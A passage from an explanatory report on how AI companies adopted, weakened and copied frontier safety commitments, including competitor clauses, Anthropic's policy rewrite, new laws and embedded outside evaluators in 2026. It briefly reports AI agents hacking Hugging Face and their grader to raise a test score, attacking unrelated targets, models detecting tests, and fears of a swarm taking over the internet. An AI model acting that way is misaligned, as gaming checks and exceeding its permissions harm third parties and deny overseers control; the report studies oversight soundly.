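Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

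| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

This combined score is 20 points higher than Anthropic's, so companies that scored lower overall must have made the best commitments on a fair number of criteria. Anthropic could have learned a lot from these companies, but it seems to have influenced them more than they influenced it. A weakness of following a leader is that companies that copy the most prominent policy also copy its gaps.

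The gap is largest in governance, where copying should have been easiest. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI, but other industries worked out decades ago how to use risk officers and internal auditors. Even so, the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. If companies had been copying mainly to learn what works, they would probably have copied these practices too. They may have avoided them because an independent risk officer, unlike a paragraph about accountability, can delay or block a release.

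Many of the commitments are also so vague that they are hard to break. Companies write that they "may consider" important steps or will take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

The percentages are more informative for comparing companies than as absolute scores. The researchers scored whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company followed it. They held a young industry to the standards of much older ones, and they accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The scores are also somewhat out of date, because six of the twelve companies issued new versions of their policies in 2026, including Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment in February.

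### Did companies keep their promises?

Nobody outside the companies can fully determine whether they follow their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments are still limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standard external audits.

The evidence from the companies is limited. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed five companies with published frameworks. It rated two frameworks as substantially implemented and one as in progress, but could not determine the status of the other two. Both "substantially implemented" ratings relied on the companies' own survey answers.

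Researchers have studied the older White House promises, made in 2023, more closely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on how well they kept them, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, with at least 60% each, and all six published frontier safety policies by the Paris deadline. Membership may have helped, but these are also large or prominent companies with staff to write such documents and reporters who ask for them.

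The White House scores depend on public information, so a company could score badly if it kept a promise without publicizing it, and fairly well if it described a weak safeguard at length. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, and many were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them.

Companies seem to have been slower to keep promises that gave outsiders access. Around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them hadn't given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. After the Seoul summit, by comparison, ten of sixteen companies published their safety policies on time, although the Bletchley figure covers only six months and some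 access may have come later. The difference makes sense, because a company controls what goes into its own document but not what an outside tester will find.

Anthropic has published a more specific record of some of its goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but a goal with a deadline and a stated comparison is much easier to check than a promise to act "as appropriate".

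### What changed inside the companies

The best-documented effect of a frontier safety policy is a set of safeguards at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the policy's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The protections include classifiers (separate programs that look for and block dangerous exchanges), limits on access, and stronger security for the model's weights. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, has emphasised how much work the protections took to build. Anthropic kept the protections when it loosened other commitments in February 2026.

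The policy probably led Anthropic to build these protections sooner and more thoroughly, though the company might have built some of them anyway, since no AI company wants to help a terrorist. The policy had specified the danger and the response before the model existed, and Anthropic implemented it when it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic did this even though the protections have a commercial cost, as biologists' complaints about the filters show.

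OpenAI's pause of August 2026 may be another case. Its policy requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches the "critical" level, and the company paused some work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The shared use of "critical" suggests that the policy shaped the decision. However, OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that its agents had hacked into other companies, so it might have paused even without the policy.

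Delays that the US government requested in 2026, such as GPT-5.6's limited preview, are poor evidence that companies' safety policies work. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. The department evidently disagreed with Anthropic's judgement that the model was safe to release.

xAI's policy looks closer to symbolic adoption. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connected crossing one of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Its reviewers gave xAI's safety framework a D, and gave a D-minus to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework.

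It is too early to tell for most of the other companies. Those whose models haven't reached a capability threshold have had little to implement beyond the tests, and G42 and Naver may not reach one for some time. A policy is hardest to follow when a safeguard isn't ready and a rival is about to release a model, so it matters who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

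## What happens when a leading AI company weakens a commitment?

If a rival is about to release a model and a company's own safeguards aren't ready, the company can delay its release or break its policy. Some companies' policies also have a clause that lets them lower their standards if a rival's are lower. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies took competitors' models into account when judging the risk of their own.

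| Company | Date of the clause | What it allowed or compared, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded in September | Lowering security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
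| Microsoft | February 2025 | Judging what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Judging what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |

Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses are mild and refer to competitors only indirectly. Meta's could be the most permissive, although it's unclear how Meta applies it. Under a literal reading, if two companies had models that could each help someone cause the same catastrophe, neither model would count as critical, because neither would be essential to causing it.

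The idea behind these clauses is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a company that guards its own may annoy customers without making anyone safer. But a company can rarely be sure this is the case. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about its rivals' models and safeguards. Many harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the danger.

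### How small steps add up

Suppose four companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than the riskiest comparable model already available. If the first model has a risk of 100, the next can have 110 and the one after that 121. Eight releases after the first model, two per company, the risk can reach 214, more than double the original, even though each company stays within its 10% limit.

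If all four had kept comparing their models with the original one, none could have gone above 110. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed comparison of this kind for one danger, new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold depends on what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster one, in which one careless company makes it acceptable for all the others to lower their safeguards at once. They leave remedies to later briefs but describe the conditions that two companies had placed on themselves.

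OpenAI promised to lower its safeguards only if it could rigorously confirm what the rival had done and judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every company kept that last promise, the sequence above couldn't start, because each release would have to be safer than the one it was compared with. But one careless company could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act, but neither promise limited how far its safeguards could fall.

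Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A company that used one of these clauses might also be easier to sue, because it would struggle to argue that a risk was unforeseeable when it had previously guarded against it.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The competitor clause, in a footnote, already allowed an exception to that commitment.

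Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

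Anthropic still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, but only in these situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that its own is safe.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, and it hasn't yet matched them.

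If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't have them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it is far enough ahead. In Granovetter's terms, its threshold for adopting the most expensive safeguards rose from almost no other companies to all of them. If other companies set the same condition, they could all be willing to adopt those safeguards, but none would go first. The exception for a clear lead may not help much, because a Chinese company was only about three months behind the best public models in December 2026.

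Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

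Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace. But it wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it weakened the commitment because of what rivals might do.

### Was it better to be honest?

Williams and Freund, also writing for GovAI, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices when a safeguard proved too difficult. It could stop and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that it added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which Williams and Freund prefer. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

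But Williams and Freund also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if it were published alongside the model. And Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models.

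The case for honesty is good, but a company could use it to drop any promise it no longer expected to keep. A commitment is valuable partly because breaking it is embarrassing.

Other critics were angrier. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both can be right, because the text could allow revisions even if staff presented the policy as a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying he would have felt betrayed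 if he had ever believed in the policy.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it narrowed access to the completely unredacted reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. That version was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page. Nine months after giving up the promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

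### Did rivals follow Anthropic down?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index offers possible evidence of this. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

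The dates don't fit that story very well. Google DeepMind introduced its competitor clause in February 2025 and OpenAI introduced its own in April 2025, ten months before version 3, so neither company could have been reacting to it. The index's main findings also don't mention any rival that cited Anthropic's decision. Some companies may have found it easier to stay vague after February 2026, but there is no good evidence that version 3 caused a new round of retreats.

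Anthropic's clause of October 2024 is more likely to be an example that others followed. Within six months, five more companies had clauses of some kind. OpenAI's, like Anthropic's, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent ones, but requires it to say so publicly. These similarities suggest copying, but METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023, including the public admission, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR.

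The first policies from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already compared their models with what else was available, so a way out of the commitments spread along with the practice of making them.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meanwhile, several of their promises to stop became weaker. The adoption game would predict this combination, since a company gives up far more by pausing than by publishing. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together.

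### How far to trust the index

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the institute collected by June 3, 2026, much of it public. Each expert graded only some of the areas and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade and score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
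|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

Anthropic therefore had the best grade for its safety framework, even after the retreat that the reviewers criticised. The four companies that didn't answer the survey came last, partly because the index counts answering as an indicator and the experts have less to credit when a company doesn't reply.

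Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with that proposal. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

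These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies. Stelling and colleagues separately warned in December 2025 that companies that measure risk against competitors could weaken their standards together.

### How companies became more secretive

AI companies also became less open about how they build their models, and a leading company was again early to do so. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long technical report but left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Eight weeks later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, although it had published both for the previous version in 2022.

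Google may have been following OpenAI, but ChatGPT had just given both companies the same new reason for secrecy by showing how valuable such a model could be. Publishing the details also breaks down easily as a practice once some companies stop. A company that continues helps its rivals and gets no help back, and few customers will leave over a missing figure for computing power. Companies that release open-weight models, such as Meta and DeepSeek, kept disclosing their models' size, which anyone could work out by downloading them.

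Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023 and rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports directly. By December 2025 it had fallen to about 40. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so those changes may explain part of the fall. Even so, the earlier improvement didn't become a lasting norm.

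### Learning or drifting?

A company can have a sensible reason for each change to its policy and still end up with a dangerous policy. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that the seals in the shuttles' booster rockets were eroding, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to delay it had to prove that it was unsafe, even though a launch should require proof of safety.

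Barkett and colleagues see the same drift in AI companies and stress that it does not require anyone to act in bad faith. The people who approved the Challenger launch thought it was safe. In AI companies, competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and safety staff may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write and enforce the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

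All of this is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". A company that learns from experience would also revise its policy. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive, which would point to drift.

Version 3 is a mixed case, because Anthropic's reasons included both a safety finding (the ambiguous biology tests) and a competitive concern (the fear of falling behind). The change to the threshold for AI that automates AI research is more worrying. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one,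 for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. The company argues that the threshold should capture a dramatic acceleration, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but outsiders could not easily tell these revisions from those of a company that kept moving the threshold as its models approached it. It would help to have someone else set the threshold.

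### Can a law stop a company from rewriting its policy?

Lawmakers in California and Europe based their rules partly on the companies' own policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a safety framework with parts familiar from those policies, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and internal governance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar document. The practice, which Anthropic began voluntarily in 2023, is now partly compulsory for Anthropic and its biggest rivals.

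A company covered by Senate Bill 53 must follow its framework and review it every year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

The company can still rewrite the framework. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which development must stop, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The duty to follow the framework could even discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because they may now be fined for breaking them.

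Senate Bill 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from issuing version 3, although the law had been in force for almost two months. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can loosen its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the framework that the law covers. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the voluntary policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

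The EU code comes closer to a pause commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define an acceptable level of risk and to go ahead with a model only if it meets that standard. They must also show their framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest companies is far more than California's maximum of $1 million.

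The code also has gaps. Meta refused to sign it, although the AI Act's requirements still apply to Meta. Williams and colleagues find that the code seems to let companies consider competitors' open models when choosing their security measures, but that it is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards. Each company also writes the first definition of acceptable risk, so how much the code prevents depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject definitions that are too lenient.

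## Did rivals follow when Anthropic moved first in autumn 2026?

Neither California's law nor the European code limits how fast a company may develop AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, the leaders of three rivals agreed within hours, but only OpenAI's Altman promised to act. By early December OpenAI had agreed to let outside assessors in, but on narrower terms than he had promised. No rival appeared to have copied Anthropic's most expensive step, delaying its next model by at least six weeks.

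### A summer of warnings

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation, known as recursive self-improvement. He was also worried by what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on an internal test. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

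Days after the break-in, AI company employees petitioned the US government for the tools to slow development later, not for an immediate slowdown. Eventually, 1,386 people signed their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Next Web traced the petition to Anthropic, which in June had called for a verifiable way to pause development.

By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed views on regulating frontier AI, with "remarkably similar prescriptions", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI then paused training before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its own training by September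 2.

Politicians got involved the week before Amodei's essay, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. With the midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The events of that week gave any AI executive good reason to say something reassuring about safety.

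### Nine hours on September 12

Berkowitz gives the times of the four leaders' statements, which differ a good deal in what they committed each company to:

| US Eastern time | Who | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slowing the rate at which AI models improve | Ongoing, "employee-like" access for outside evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay ("Dario is right") | Nothing |
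| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier | The same access for outside evaluators |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan, though its details "need working through" | Nothing |

None of the four leaders, including Amodei, promised that day to develop AI more slowly. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, and wrote that it didn't mean halting training. His plan left limits on speed to a later step that companies would take together. The leaders had therefore agreed on a direction but not a speed, so a company could keep its existing schedule without breaking its word.

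Musk's support was the biggest surprise, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. He had a business reason to be on good terms with Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Altman repeated the phrase about pacing the frontier from Amodei's essay, but AI company employees had already used it in July, in a letter that Amodei linked to. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman added that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks.

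OpenAI's decision not to go public that year, perhaps the most expensive decision in that Saturday's news, had nothing to do with the essay. In a Fortune interview recorded on Friday, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. He may have had financial reasons too. Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example and went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay.

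Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was also suspicious, and said Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

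Sacks's test is fair for some practices but not others. A company that believes in outside evaluators can let them in whatever its rivals do, so if it waits for a law, people should doubt its sincerity. Slowing down is closer to the adoption game at r = 4, where each company would gain from a common rule but lose by acting alone, so a company could sincerely want the rule and still refuse to slow down by itself.

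### What an embedded evaluator can see

Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its public release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also argues that a company may use a dangerous model internally for a long time before releasing it, and that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Testing the model alone cannot reveal those procedures, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

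Amodei wanted evaluators to have offices, badges and company laptops, similar to how bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. The arrangement resembles INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, except that the evaluators would stay at the company.

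Amodei also considered evaluators the key to verifying any future slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding new AI models undermines a joint slowdown, and an evaluator inside each company could make this much harder. Evaluators might therefore eventually help companies agree on speed as well.

Auditors need both access and something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits before companies have made claims specific enough to audit. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a test may have learned to game it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, likewise thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

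### From promise to practice

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Their pledges included partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This required much less than employee-like access, because an auditor who visits once a year and reads some documents might satisfy it. Amodei later wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to his own. He may have influenced it, but outside audits are a common idea, and the timing alone isn't good evidence that he did.

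On October 15, 33 days after its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require the team to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

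These terms were a real change from METR's earlier work for Anthropic. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it didn't.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different job:

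- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
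- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

OpenAI chose METR even though METR was already working inside its biggest rival. Arthur Andersen's former clients tended to avoid sharing an auditor with a rival. But few organisations can assess a frontier model, and METR had already worked with OpenAI, so OpenAI may not have had many choices.

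| | Anthropic's scheme for METR | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | Specific questions agreed with each assessor |
| Access to staff and internal messages | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Limited contact with staff, and no access to the company's Slack messages |
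| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information, and METR can say so | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |

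The two schemes differ much more in what evaluators can see than in what they can publish.

### What METR was allowed to tell the public

Two reports that METR published on November 5 are the best available evidence of what such access achieves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company seems unlikely to publicise that finding by itself, which is a good sign that METR was free to disagree.

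The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster.

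That reason is plausible and has a safety argument behind it, since publishing the information might speed up the race. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, which helps. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

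The report still raised concerns outside the company about how close AI companies were to letting AI build its successors, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had therefore let in people whose findings could make things harder for it, which made this more than symbolic adoption.

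### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised to "do the same" as Anthropic, but many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages, which might have shown what worried staff.

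The rules on conversations with employees are quite restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem without the company's knowledge.

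The most convincing critic is Transluce, one of the participants. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further requests for access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

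Goodfire's role is harder to describe as independent evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from checking whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

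OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access does seem valuable, because outsiders may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

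OpenAI's defence explains why it might start small, but not why Altman promised employee-like access. He gave no deadline, and Transluce expects broader access in a second round in early 2027, although the details aren't final. So far OpenAI has partly done what it promised. If the second round is no broader than the first, it will be fair to say that OpenAI broke its promise.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord's standard. The Accord may therefore have given every signatory a reason to bring in outsiders, but also given OpenAI an easier standard to measure itself against. A weak common rule can give companies an excuse to do less than the leader.

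### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have announced embedded evaluators with employee-like access by early December. The Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which reviewed the industry's positions four days after Amodei's essay, listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to such evaluators. Hassabis's and Musk's endorsements therefore seem to have led to little that outsiders could check.

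The Accord covers all three companies, including SpaceXAI through its parent, SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House also wants minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

The details of those arrangements will be more informative than whether the companies meet the deadline. If Google gives outsiders desks, internal tools and the freedom to publish, it will have gone well beyond the Accord, and Anthropic's example would be a likely reason. If it only hires an auditor to review its paperwork, the Accord is enough to explain that. Hiring an auditor in the last week of December would also suggest a response to the deadline much more than imitation, as with the seven safety policies that companies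 published around the Paris summit.

### The delay that nobody has matched

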